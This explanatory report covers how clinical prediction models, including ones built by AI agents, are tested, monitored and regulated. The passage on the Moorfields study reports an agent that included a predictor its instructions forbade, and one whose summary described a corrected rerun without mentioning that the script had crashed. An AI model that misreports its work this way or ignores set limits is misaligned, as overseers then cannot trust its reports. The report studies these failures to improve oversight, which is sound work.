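Net benefit credits a model for every correct flag, even if staff don't act on it. In a trial of a model that predicts blood clots in hospitalised children (Vanderbilt University Medical Center [VUMC], 2023), staff in the study group received recommendations to start blood thinners in high-risk patients. They followed the recommendations only 25.8% of the time, and the rate of clots did not differ between the study and control groups.

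One of the researchers said that the model had not failed and that doctors may have been reluctant to accept its recommendations. This is plausible. No patient who received blood thinners on the study's advice had a bleeding complication, but the trial can't show whether more children would have avoided clots if doctors had always followed the advice.

If staff at the hypothetical hospital acted on a random 25.8% of alerts, about 31 of the 120 correctly flagged patients would get a monitored bed. The net benefit would fall from 0.0068 to 0.0018, even before counting the time staff spend on alerts they dismiss. Staff might start ignoring the alerts because about nine in ten flagged patients survive anyway.

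### Predictions that make themselves true

A model can also do harm when staff follow it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It decides to treat only those most likely to survive six months, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most.

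With some invented numbers, the model's AUROC improves as a result:

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUROC for predicting survival | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Thirty more patients have died, but a hospital that monitors only AUROC would conclude that the model has improved. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful policies of this kind sometimes raised AUROC by more than 0.1, even though the treatment helped patients on average.

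A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 60% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. However, the hospital might respond by recalibrating the model to predict 30% survival for these patients, which would seem to confirm that they were too ill to treat.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. Without it, fewer of them survive. If ECMO later improves enough to help them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

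### Success that looks like failure

The invented hospital treats high-risk patients instead of excluding them, so a successful model would appear to get worse. Suppose monitored beds are extremely effective and prevent 60% of deaths among the 1,100 flagged patients. Deaths in this group fall from 120 to 48, while the other 80 deaths are unaffected. The flag's AUROC, treating it as a yes-or-no prediction, falls from 0.75 to 0.63. The model also predicted 200 deaths, but only 128 occur. The hospital might withdraw the model for inaccuracy even though treating the patients it flagged had prevented 72 deaths.

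Retraining could do the same damage less visibly. In the new records, only 48 of the 1,100 flagged patients (4.4%) died. A model trained on these records would give similar patients a risk of 4.4%, below the 5% threshold, so they would no longer get monitored beds and the 72 deaths would return. The agent could not detect this from its validation score, because the validation patients had the beds too.

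Adding a column that shows who got a monitored bed would not be enough, because the hospital assigns the bed after the prediction and using it as an ordinary predictor would be leakage. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend considering methods that predict a patient's risk under a particular treatment, such as the risk of death without a monitored bed. These methods need records of similar patients who didn't get a monitored bed, and a hospital that strictly follows its model will have few of them.

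van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model can't change outcomes and stay perfectly calibrated. If its predictions are correct both before and after a hospital starts acting on them, either nobody's treatment changed or the change made no difference. The proof applies to a simplified setting with two groups of patients, where the hospital previously treated everyone or nobody. With real data, a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed. If monitored beds prevented 12 of the 200 deaths, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths would be 0.94, well within the range of chance.

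### Silent running and pilots

Before clinicians use a model, a hospital can run it on live data without showing them the predictions, as in the local validation described earlier. This silent trial measures the model's accuracy in patients whose care it has not influenced, which is harder to do once staff act on the predictions.

*The silent trial* reports that a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants had an AUROC of 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, on live data. Without the silent stage, doctors would have received those predictions. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

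The invented hospital may see too few deaths during a silent trial, so it could measure a more immediate outcome that is correlated with death, an approach *AI as an intervention* suggests. Emergency transfers to intensive care, for example, may be more common. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites another review from the same year that found no formal guidance on how to run silent trials and wide variation in how researchers report them.

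The next stage is a small trial in which clinicians see the predictions and researchers watch closely for problems. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* describes one for an alert about the risk of opioid overdose in primary care. The researchers review adverse events every week and assess whether the alert is usable and fits into doctors' routines. Every participating doctor can receive the alert, so the pilot has no control group and can't show whether the alert prevents overdoses. It is meant to help researchers decide whether a larger randomised trial is worthwhile.

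*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a gradient-boosted tree model that recalculates each patient's overdose risk every week. Researchers checked the model's calibration and fairness during four months of silent running at UPMC, a health system based in Pennsylvania, and designed a three-arm randomised trial to follow in UPMC's primary care practices. The alert threshold is the 92.5th percentile of risk in the training data. This helps keep the number of alerts manageable, but it doesn't reflect how many false alarms are acceptable for each overdose prevented.

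### Randomised trials

A randomised trial can show whether patients do better because clinicians have the predictions. Researchers usually randomise wards, practices or doctors rather than individual patients (a cluster-randomised trial), because a doctor who sees alerts for some patients may start treating the others differently.

CONCERN, an early warning system, did well in such a trial. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial covered 74 hospital units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions. In units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, a difference of one death per 250 patients. Patients in the CONCERN units also had shorter stays. A 42% lower death rate is a very large effect for a warning system, and similar systems based on vital signs and laboratory tests have had mixed results, so repeating the trial elsewhere would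 be valuable.

CONCERN predicts deterioration partly from how often and when nurses check on a patient, according to Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. It therefore relies on staff's suspicions, which had earlier made the Epic sepsis model look more useful than it was. In CONCERN this is intentional, because the rest of the team can see from the score that a nurse is worried. Measuring the score's accuracy could not have shown whether sharing that worry helps patients.

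Another randomised trial, with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients, tested a model that alerted physicians when a patient's electrocardiogram indicated a high risk of death. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports that the trial met its primary outcome.

Without randomisation, a similar result would be much harder to interpret. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* describes a one-year study in which 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions triggered an alert. Staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of these patients within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of them, compared with 2.07% of the other patients with alerts, but there were only about 46 arrests in total. The researchers adjusted for some differences between the groups, but staff had chosen whom to reassess. Patients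 whose hearts stopped soon after the alert also had less time to be reassessed first, which could make the response look more effective than it was.

The invented hospital is too small to test on its own whether the model reduces deaths. If staff follow every alert and a monitored bed saves one in ten of the flagged patients who would otherwise die, using the model prevents 12 of the 200 deaths and lowers the death rate from 2.00% to 1.88%. A trial would need about 200,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction, and more if it randomised wards instead of patients. The hospital would have to run the trial with many others or measure a more common outcome.

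Few AI medical devices have been tested for their effect on patient outcomes. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) covers 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

The trials above tested models built by people. The evidence on agent-built models in the preceding sections comes from stored data. Bao and colleagues' study, for example, used no prospectively collected data. This evidence can't show whether staff would act on an agent-built model's predictions or whether patients would benefit.

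### Monitoring after launch

Once staff act on the predictions, a change in AUROC can mean either benefit or harm. van Amsterdam and colleagues show how to interpret it in their simplified setting:

| Patients treated under the model | Before the model | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of a bad outcome | nobody treated | harm | benefit |
| High risk of a bad outcome | everyone treated | benefit | harm |
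| Good chance of a good outcome | nobody treated | benefit | harm |
| Good chance of a good outcome | everyone treated | harm | benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the last row. The invented hospital is closest to the first row, but it already monitored some patients before it had the model, so the table is only a rough guide. AUROC can also fall because the patients or the data have changed, as in the silent trial on infants' kidneys.

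The hospital therefore has to track treatment and outcomes as well as accuracy. For each admission, it could store the model version, the predicted risk, whether staff saw an alert, what they did and what happened to the patient. A fall in deaths after launch would be encouraging but weak evidence that the model helped, since a new sepsis protocol or a mild winter could also reduce deaths. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for clear ownership of models and plans for withdrawing them, but few studies of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in practice.

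Keeping a control group after launch would make monitoring much more informative. The hospital could hide the predictions from a random half of its admitting teams and compare death rates between the two groups of patients. This would measure the model's effect, though imprecisely at one hospital. An agent could also use the control group's records for retraining, since the model wouldn't have influenced them. Those records would include about 100 deaths for every 10,000 admissions to the hospital. But if the model proved to save lives, withholding it from half the patients would be hard to justify.

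## What reporting standards and regulators require

A hospital that has built and tested a model must still meet outside requirements before using it on patients. Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose in a paper. Appraisal tools help readers judge whether the results are likely to be biased. Medical device law determines whether the hospital may use the model, and on what conditions. Meeting one set of requirements doesn't guarantee meeting the others, since researchers can report a poor model completely and honestly.

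### What a paper should disclose

TRIPOD+AI, the guideline from Collins and colleagues, has 27 items, some with several parts. It applies to prediction models built with any statistical or machine-learning method, so it covers an agent's models too. These items matter most for the failures described so far:

- **Intended use (3b):** the target patients, the users and the model's place in the care pathway.
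- **Prediction time (8a and 9b):** the outcome and its time horizon, and how and when staff measured each predictor.
- **Data splitting (12a and 21):** how the researchers divided the data, and the number of patients and outcomes in each analysis, including tuning.
- **Model building (12c):** the type of model and "all model building steps", including tuning.
- **Calibration (12e and 13):** the measures and plots used to evaluate the model, any rebalancing of the classes and any recalibration afterwards.
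- **External validation (16):** differences between the development and test data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors.

When an agent builds the model, "all model building steps" arguably includes the versions it tried and discarded. But no item requires researchers to state that an agent made the choices, which LLM it used or how many times they ran the agent.

Researchers can satisfy some TRIPOD+AI items by stating that they didn't do something, such as prepare a protocol or make their code available. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist doesn't prescribe how to build or test a model and isn't a tool for judging quality. It sets no minimum AUROC or maximum calibration error, and it doesn't require a test at another hospital. A scoring system published in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) measures how completely a paper reports these items, so a paper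 on a model with an AUROC of 0.52 could get full marks.

### How a reader judges the risk of bias

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging how well researchers developed and evaluated a prediction model. It has 16 questions about development and 18 about evaluation. The two sets are separate because how well a model was built doesn't determine whether its test results are accurate. Both sets cover the patients, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. The reader answers each question on a scale from yes to no, or with "no information", and then rates concern about each of the four areas as low, high or unclear.

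The table shows which items and questions should expose the main failures in agent-built models.

| Failure | TRIPOD+AI items | PROBAST+AI question, in brief | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses length of stay | 9b | Were the predictors available at the time of intended use? | a diagnosis dated to admission that a coder entered after discharge |
| The agent tunes on the test data | 12a, 12c, 21 | Is there evidence that the researchers avoided data leakage? | requests for test scores that nobody logged |
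| The reported score is the best of 100 | 12c | If the researchers used resampling, did they repeat every development step in it? | attempts from an earlier run |
| The agent counts each death 49 times | 13 | Did the researchers recalibrate the model? | a poor correction fitted to few deaths |
| The test set has equal numbers of deaths and survivors | 13, 21 | Did the evaluation use data without a correction for imbalance? | rebalancing before the researchers received the data |
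| The model outputs ranks as probabilities | 12e, 15 | Did the evaluation cover calibration, discrimination and net benefit? | whether a reported calibration error is acceptable |
| Deaths in a hospice count as survival | 8a | Does the outcome match the reader's intended use? | the problem itself, if the reader doesn't think of hospices |

Moons and colleagues define data leakage as development data getting into the evaluation, which is narrower than Kapoor and Narayanan's definition. A predictor recorded too late therefore comes under the question about availability, and a reader who checked only the leakage question could miss it.

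Reviewers have a lot of discretion, so two careful reviewers could rate the same paper differently. One "no" doesn't automatically put an area at high risk, although some reviewers treat it that way. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, for example, applies this stricter rule.

Moons and colleagues also allow a model to get a low overall rating for risk of bias without external validation if the researchers used a large dataset and some form of internal validation, and the other three areas raise little concern. The invented hospital's dataset, with 200 deaths, probably wouldn't count as large.

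Moons and colleagues also distinguish bias from imprecision, such as the wide margin of error in an AUROC based on 40 deaths. One of their questions is whether the sample size was reasonable, but they set no minimum.

The tool works badly when papers leave out the facts it needs. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version because many of the papers it reviewed didn't report leakage safeguards, tuning or calibration. Its reviewers expected the new version to reveal mostly poor reporting rather than proven bias. Agents could report more completely than people, because software can log every step automatically. Software can also answer some of the tool's questions, as LeakBench's verifier does for the availability of predictors, but a person still has to decide whether an outcome is "appropriate".

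### The first use on patients

DECIDE-AI covers early, small studies in which a model's output affects real care, such as the pilot trials described earlier. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. The items focus on whether the system is useful at small scale, whether it is safe, how people work with it and what a larger trial would need.

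The intended-use item is more detailed than its counterpart in TRIPOD+AI. According to the checklist reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, researchers should describe the condition, the patients, current standard practice, the users, how the system will fit into care and its potential effect on patients. For the invented hospital, this means explaining who gets a monitored bed now and how the model would change that.

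Vasey and colleagues define a system's version as a unique reference for the state of all its components at a given time. If an agent rebuilt the model halfway through a six-month pilot, the pilot would have tested two versions, and the researchers would need to check whether performance changed. DECIDE-AI should also help reveal alerts that staff ignore or misunderstand. Like the other two documents, it sets no pass mark, so the hospital has to decide how many false alarms are too many.

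### A hospital builds its own sepsis score

Suppose a team at the invented hospital has an agent build a sepsis score for its own wards. The score uses vital signs, blood tests and previous diagnoses. It updates every hour and alerts a nurse when the risk passes a threshold. The hospital doesn't sell the score or share it. Its legal position depends on where the hospital is:

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
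|---|---|---|---|
| Is the score a medical device? | yes | yes | almost certainly |
| Who is responsible as its maker? | probably the hospital | the hospital | the hospital |
| Does own use need outside approval? | unclear | no, if the hospital meets the in-house conditions | generally no |
| Does supplying it to other hospitals need approval? | yes | yes | yes, in most cases |

### United States: when software is a device

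The 21st Century Cures Act excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets the Act. The current version dates from 29 January 2026. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these conditions:

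1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as an electrocardiogram trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's laboratory results or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

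The sepsis score fails the third and fourth conditions. FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. FDA considers this a specific diagnostic output that supports a time-critical decision. Hourly updates are another problem, because FDA treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern.

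Removing the alarm probably wouldn't change the answer. FDA says software for time-critical decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure.

Whether the hospital's original model, which predicts at admission if a patient will die, counts as a device is less clear. FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant, but it does intend to regulate software that predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. The admission model uses a single set of vital signs, which generally doesn't count as a pattern. However, it's probably a device because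 staff need the prediction quickly to assign a monitored bed.

Non-urgent software can count as a medical device if it is poorly documented. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the fourth condition because doctors can't see what information it uses, which variables mattered most or whether the development and validation data were independent. A hospital would have the same problem if it didn't know what its agent did.

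### United States: the maker and the evidence

The guidance doesn't address hospitals that build software for themselves. Under a separate FDA policy on device software, licensed practitioners are not manufacturers if they make software solely for their own practice and don't promote it to others. It is less clear whether this covers a hospital whose data team builds a score for every ward. The company that supplies the agent is unlikely to be the manufacturer, because it sells a general tool and the hospital chose the medical purpose. If the hospital supplied the score to others, it would be a manufacturer and would normally need FDA authorisation first.

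A manufacturer seeking authorisation must provide evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. There is no general minimum AUROC. For the hospital's own use, FDA's recommendations on the fourth condition are a sensible minimum, even though the score can't meet that condition. They include a plain-language description of the inputs, method, development data and validation results, and of any patient groups in which performance is untested or varies widely. The software should also show when a patient's data is missing or unexpected.

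FDA now offers less general guidance on such evidence because on 7 January 2026 it withdrew its 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026). The guidance issued three weeks later still refers readers to the version published by an international group of regulators.

Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), manufacturers can seek permission in advance for some future changes to an AI device by submitting a plan for them. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application each time. Other changes may still need a new application. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, which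 covers an earlier version of the guidance, lists the plan's three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact.

Retraining the same boosted-tree model each year on new admissions could fit a plan that describes model changes in advance. Letting an agent build whichever model scores best probably couldn't, because nobody can describe those changes beforehand.

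### European Union: device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease, so the sepsis score is a medical device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, on a scale from I to III. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, so the sepsis score would probably be class IIb or III. A company selling it would need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices.

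Article 5(5) of the regulation offers hospitals another route. A hospital can make a device for its own patients without a notified body if it meets several conditions, including these:

- It doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It justifies in writing why no equivalent product on the market can meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.
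- It documents the device's design, manufacturing process and performance, and publishes a declaration about it.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

The device must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, so the hospital needs evidence that the score works as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. No outside body checks this before the score is used.

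The condition about equivalent products may be the hardest to meet, because companies already sell sepsis scores. Saving money on a licence wouldn't satisfy it. The best evidence would be a comparison of the agent-built score with a commercial one on the hospital's own patients.

### European Union: the AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires a third party, such as a notified body, to assess it. These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

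According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in Annex III of the Act.

The in-house route involves no notified body, so the ward score appears to fall outside the high-risk category. But Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. If the emergency department used the score to decide whom to see first, the high-risk duties would probably apply from December 2027. The hospital would then be the deployer, because it uses the system, and also the provider, because it developed the system and put it into service for its own use.

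The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The hospital has to give this job to people with the necessary training and authority. A nurse who sees only "sepsis risk 14%" can't do it well, so the display should at least show the main inputs and any missing data. A named doctor should also have the power to switch the score off.

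### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as it does other devices. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. A hospital that makes a device and uses it only on its own patients generally doesn't need the conformity mark required for products on the market, but it needs the mark before supplying the device to a separate organisation. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

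In England, NHS clinical safety standards also apply. One covers organisations that make health software and another covers those that use it, so a hospital that builds and uses its own score should meet both. A clinical safety officer must oversee an assessment of what could go wrong, such as a missed alert when the laboratory feed fails. In 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

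### Where agents strain the rules

An agent can make hundreds of decisions in 12 hours, and its final script won't show why the agent dropped a blood test or changed the definition of sepsis. The EU's in-house route requires documentation of the manufacturing process, which for this score is largely the agent's run, so the hospital should keep the instructions, the LLM version, the code and the full log. A 500-page log that nobody has read is poor evidence that anyone understands the device, so somebody also has to write a short account of the main choices and take responsibility for them.

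Given the same data and instructions, an agent can produce a different model each time, as Sarwal and colleagues found with o3-mini-high. A hospital can still comply with device law if it chooses one model, freezes it and treats that model as the device. A frozen model normally gives the same prediction for the same patient. The test results apply only to that model, even if another run of the same agent produces one with an identical AUROC.

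Rebuilding a model frequently requires fresh test data each time and can bring new legal duties. The AI Act gives a grace period to high-risk systems already in use before the new dates, but it ends if their design changes significantly. A triage score installed in November 2027 could lose that protection if an agent replaced its algorithm six months later. The hospital can reduce the problem by limiting the agent to retraining a fixed type of model with fixed predictors, and by keeping the old version unless the new one passes a test agreed in advance.

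### Are new rules needed?

The argument for relying on existing rules is that a model affects patients in the same way whoever or whatever wrote its code. A leaking predictor does as much harm in a statistician's model as in an agent's. Moons and colleagues similarly use the same questions for regression and machine learning, because they consider a strict division between the two a false dichotomy.

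Some critics think regulators demand too much. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports complaints that FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions that arguably had no basis in law and held back innovation. One of these critics now chairs the Senate's health committee. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council have given the Commission power to limit AI Act duties where product law already provides equivalent protection.

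Vasey and colleagues argue that AI systems need their own guideline for early clinical studies, partly because the systems can change during a study and their effect depends on how people use them. Moons and colleagues attribute the poor quality of published models partly to a lack of scrutiny, and describe the use of prediction models as "largely unregulated and non-standardised". Agents that build models make both problems worse, although neither group was writing about them.

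The existing rules seem adequate for frozen models that companies sell, provided the reporting checklists add the agent and LLM used, the instructions, the number of runs and the number of models tried. The case for new rules is stronger for models that hospitals build themselves. Exemptions for in-house devices did limited harm when a model took a team months to build and few hospitals had such a team. With an agent, one hospital could build 50 models in a year. In Great Britain and perhaps the United States, it could start using all of them without a regulator knowing they exist. A public register of hospital-built models, with test results for each version, would be a modest remedy.

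## What expert review finds, costs and misses

Keeping records and naming a responsible person protect patients only if someone can tell a good model from a bad one. Several 2026 studies describe what clinicians, statisticians and data scientists found when they examined agents' work.

The most detailed account of expert review concerns HACHI, a system from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) that builds simple models from clinical notes. Each model adds up the answers to five or ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness. An agent proposes the questions, an LLM answers them from each patient's notes, and the agent keeps a new question if it raises the validation AUROC. After each complete run, or round, a team reviews the result and changes the agent's instructions, data or code. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari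 and colleagues, 2026) describes two case studies.

### Four rounds on a head-injury model

The first model estimates whether a child who comes to the emergency department after a blow to the head has a traumatic brain injury. It could help doctors decide which children need a CT scan, whose radiation can cause cancer. The reviewers were a clinician from the children's emergency department, a data analyst and three data scientists. They began with 400 children who had a brain injury and 400 who didn't, from the Oakland and Mission Bay campuses of one children's hospital. To prevent leakage, they used only the history and examination section of the doctors' notes, and they included other notes only if the time stamp was before the scan.

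| Round | AUROC | What the reviewers found | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | The model used "brain bleed" and whether the note mentioned a coma score | Removed children with an earlier diagnosis or scan result; required questions about the patient, not the note |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Required each predictor to raise or lower the risk as the LLM would expect |
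| 3 | 0.90 | AUROC was 0.93 at Oakland and 0.71 at Mission Bay | Gave the two campuses equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | AUROC was 0.93 at Oakland and 0.86 at Mission Bay | Stopped |

Doctors typically learn of a brain bleed from a scan, so a model that helps decide whether to scan can't use that information. Half of the affected children had come from another emergency department with a diagnosis or scan results. Others had notes that mentioned scan results but were time-stamped before the scan, perhaps because staff started a note early and added to it later. After the team removed these children, 304 of the 400 with a brain injury remained, and the AUROC of the round 1 model fell from 0.92 to 0.88.

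Whether a note mentions the coma score depends on what the staff thought worth writing down, so the model had partly learned their writing habits.

A plausible explanation for the gap between campuses is that Oakland supplied three times as many patients, and loss of consciousness was a strong predictor there but a weak one at Mission Bay. Feng and colleagues' January preprint gave an AUROC of 0.80 at Mission Bay after the reweighting, instead of 0.86, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, though both figures are well above 0.71.

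The change after round 2 is the most questionable. A normal coma score shouldn't raise a child's risk, so the result suggested a problem in the data. For example, staff may have recorded normal scores mainly for children who worried them. The new rule stops the agent from choosing such a predictor, but the problem is still in the data and could affect other predictors.

On the cleaned data, three rounds of feedback raised the AUROC only from 0.88 to 0.91. Each figure would have a margin of error of about 0.025 even if the test set had included all 304 injured children and 400 others. The reviewers also saw the model's performance on the held-out test data after each round, so by round 4 that data was serving as validation data. The reviews probably helped more by removing a predictor that wouldn't exist in real use than by raising the AUROC.

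Feng and colleagues list the feedback for each round, and none of it is about calibration. Because the sample had similar numbers of children with and without a brain injury, the predicted risks will be far too high unless somebody corrects them.

The final model still compared well with PECARN, the rule doctors use most often for this decision. It had 91% sensitivity and 81% specificity, compared with 94% and 56% for PECARN, so it would spare many more uninjured children a scan. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to PECARN because the researchers had to reconstruct its items from the notes.

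### A kidney-injury model and the cost of review

The second model predicts kidney injury within seven days of general surgery, using the anaesthetist's preoperative notes. An anaesthetist, a data analyst and two data scientists reviewed three rounds. They also tested each round's model on patients from the following nine months.

| Round | Main change | AUROC | AUROC in later patients |
|---|---|---|---|
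| 1 | none | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | added surgical factors, such as high-risk or minimally invasive surgery | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 3 | defined each question more precisely and considered medicines | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The team knew that the type of operation often affects risk more than the patient's characteristics. The agent had left out the type of operation because the default instructions covered only patients, so the review partly corrected a human mistake. The improvement from round 2 persisted in later patients, but the small improvement from round 3 did not. More precise questions may still be worthwhile, because two doctors are more likely to agree on whether a patient faces "anticipated blood loss > 500 mL" than on whether the surgery is "high-risk".

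The researchers also built a model without any rounds of expert review, using 30 risk factors suggested by OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches the medical literature. It did nearly as well as the reviewed model at first, with an AUROC of 0.70, but in later patients its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.76 for the reviewed model. Even the reviewed model, at a sensitivity of 92%, flagged about seven in ten patients who didn't develop a kidney injury.

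The teams spent one to two hours per round reviewing and giving feedback. UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) puts the total at under eight hours, for a process that often takes months. That total doesn't include assembling the data or changing the code. If all five members of the head-injury team spent two hours on each of four rounds, the reviews alone would take 40 person-hours.

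### Good plans followed by wrong code

HACHI's models are short enough to read in a minute, but most agents produce long programs in which errors are easy to miss. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Keane and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this happens. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used data from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London to redo a published survival analysis of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. A survival analysis estimates the time until an event, in this case mainly a patient reaching good vision. The agent had to make many of the decisions about the cohort, the predictors and the calculation of concordance that it would face in building a risk model for use in care.

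The researchers ran the agent 27 times. In nine runs it only proposed research questions, in nine it wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out, and in nine it carried out a plan the researchers had written. Each group of nine was split evenly among three versions of Claude (Chat, Code and Cowork, which is the most autonomous). The researchers then compared the code and results with the published analysis.

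| Error | Runs affected | Published analysis | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes missing from the cohort | 7 of 9 with the agent's own plan, including all Chat and Code runs | 5,978 eyes | 5,794 eyes |
| Distorted effect of starting vision, after the agent included a forbidden predictor | 4 of 8 completed runs with the researchers' plan | hazard ratio 1.43 | 1.22 to 1.26 |
| Follow-up split into too many rows | 1 Cowork run with the researchers' plan | concordance 0.749 | 0.867 |

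The 184 eyes were missing because of a strict inequality, which meant "more than" where "at least" was intended. They made up only 3% of the cohort, and the median time to good vision stayed at about two years, so nothing in the results would have made a reader suspect an error.

The forbidden predictor was the number of injections a patient received. This number grows during follow-up, so it isn't known at the start. In their plan, the researchers told the agent to leave it out of the formula and explained why. The agent copied the data structure from the plan but included the injection count anyway.

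A good plan written by the agent did not guarantee correct code either. The most precise plan called for measuring vision in steps of five letters on the eye chart, but the script divided vision into categories and crashed. The agent's summary described a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash. Another of the best plans excluded the injection count, but its code included it. The vaguest plan led to one of only two correct cohorts. A hospital that approves an agent's plan therefore still has to check that the code follows it.

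The run with a concordance of 0.867 used Python instead of R and divided the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the published analysis. A reader would probably have welcomed the higher concordance, but the run's results also "paradoxically" linked better vision at the start to keeping good vision for a shorter time. An eye doctor could see that this was suspicious without reading any code.

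The researchers found that some predictors in the published analysis violated an assumption of the statistical model, and that the code ignored the fact that some measurements came from the same patient. The original authors and the journal's reviewers had apparently missed these faults or let them pass. None of the agent's runs tested the assumption at first. When the researchers told the agent to run such checks, it did so in 17 of 18 runs, so a standing instruction may be enough to fix this kind of omission.

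### Why repeating the analysis did not help

If three statisticians worked independently and each had a 10% chance of making a particular mistake, all three would make it only once in a thousand times. Three runs of the same LLM are not independent, because they share the same tendencies. If the LLM tends to write a strict inequality, it will probably do so in all three.

The agent chose the wrong cohort in seven of the nine runs where it wrote its own plan. A majority vote across those runs would also have chosen the wrong cohort, and the agreement between them would have made a reviewer more confident in the wrong number.

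Repeating the analysis helps catch errors that occur in only some runs. The concordance of 0.867 would have stood out beside the 0.753 from another run with the same plan. To catch errors that every run shares, a hospital needs a check that isn't prone to the same errors. A statistician could write a separate cohort query using the same written definition. Another LLM might help, though it could make the same mistake. A simpler test is to invent a patient exactly on the boundary and see whether the code includes her.

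### Clinicians who direct the agent

Experts can also intervene before the agent builds anything. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from University Hospital Aachen in which a clinician explains in plain language what a model should do. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 turns the request into a specification for the clinician to check, then makes up to 30 attempts to improve the model without access to the test set.

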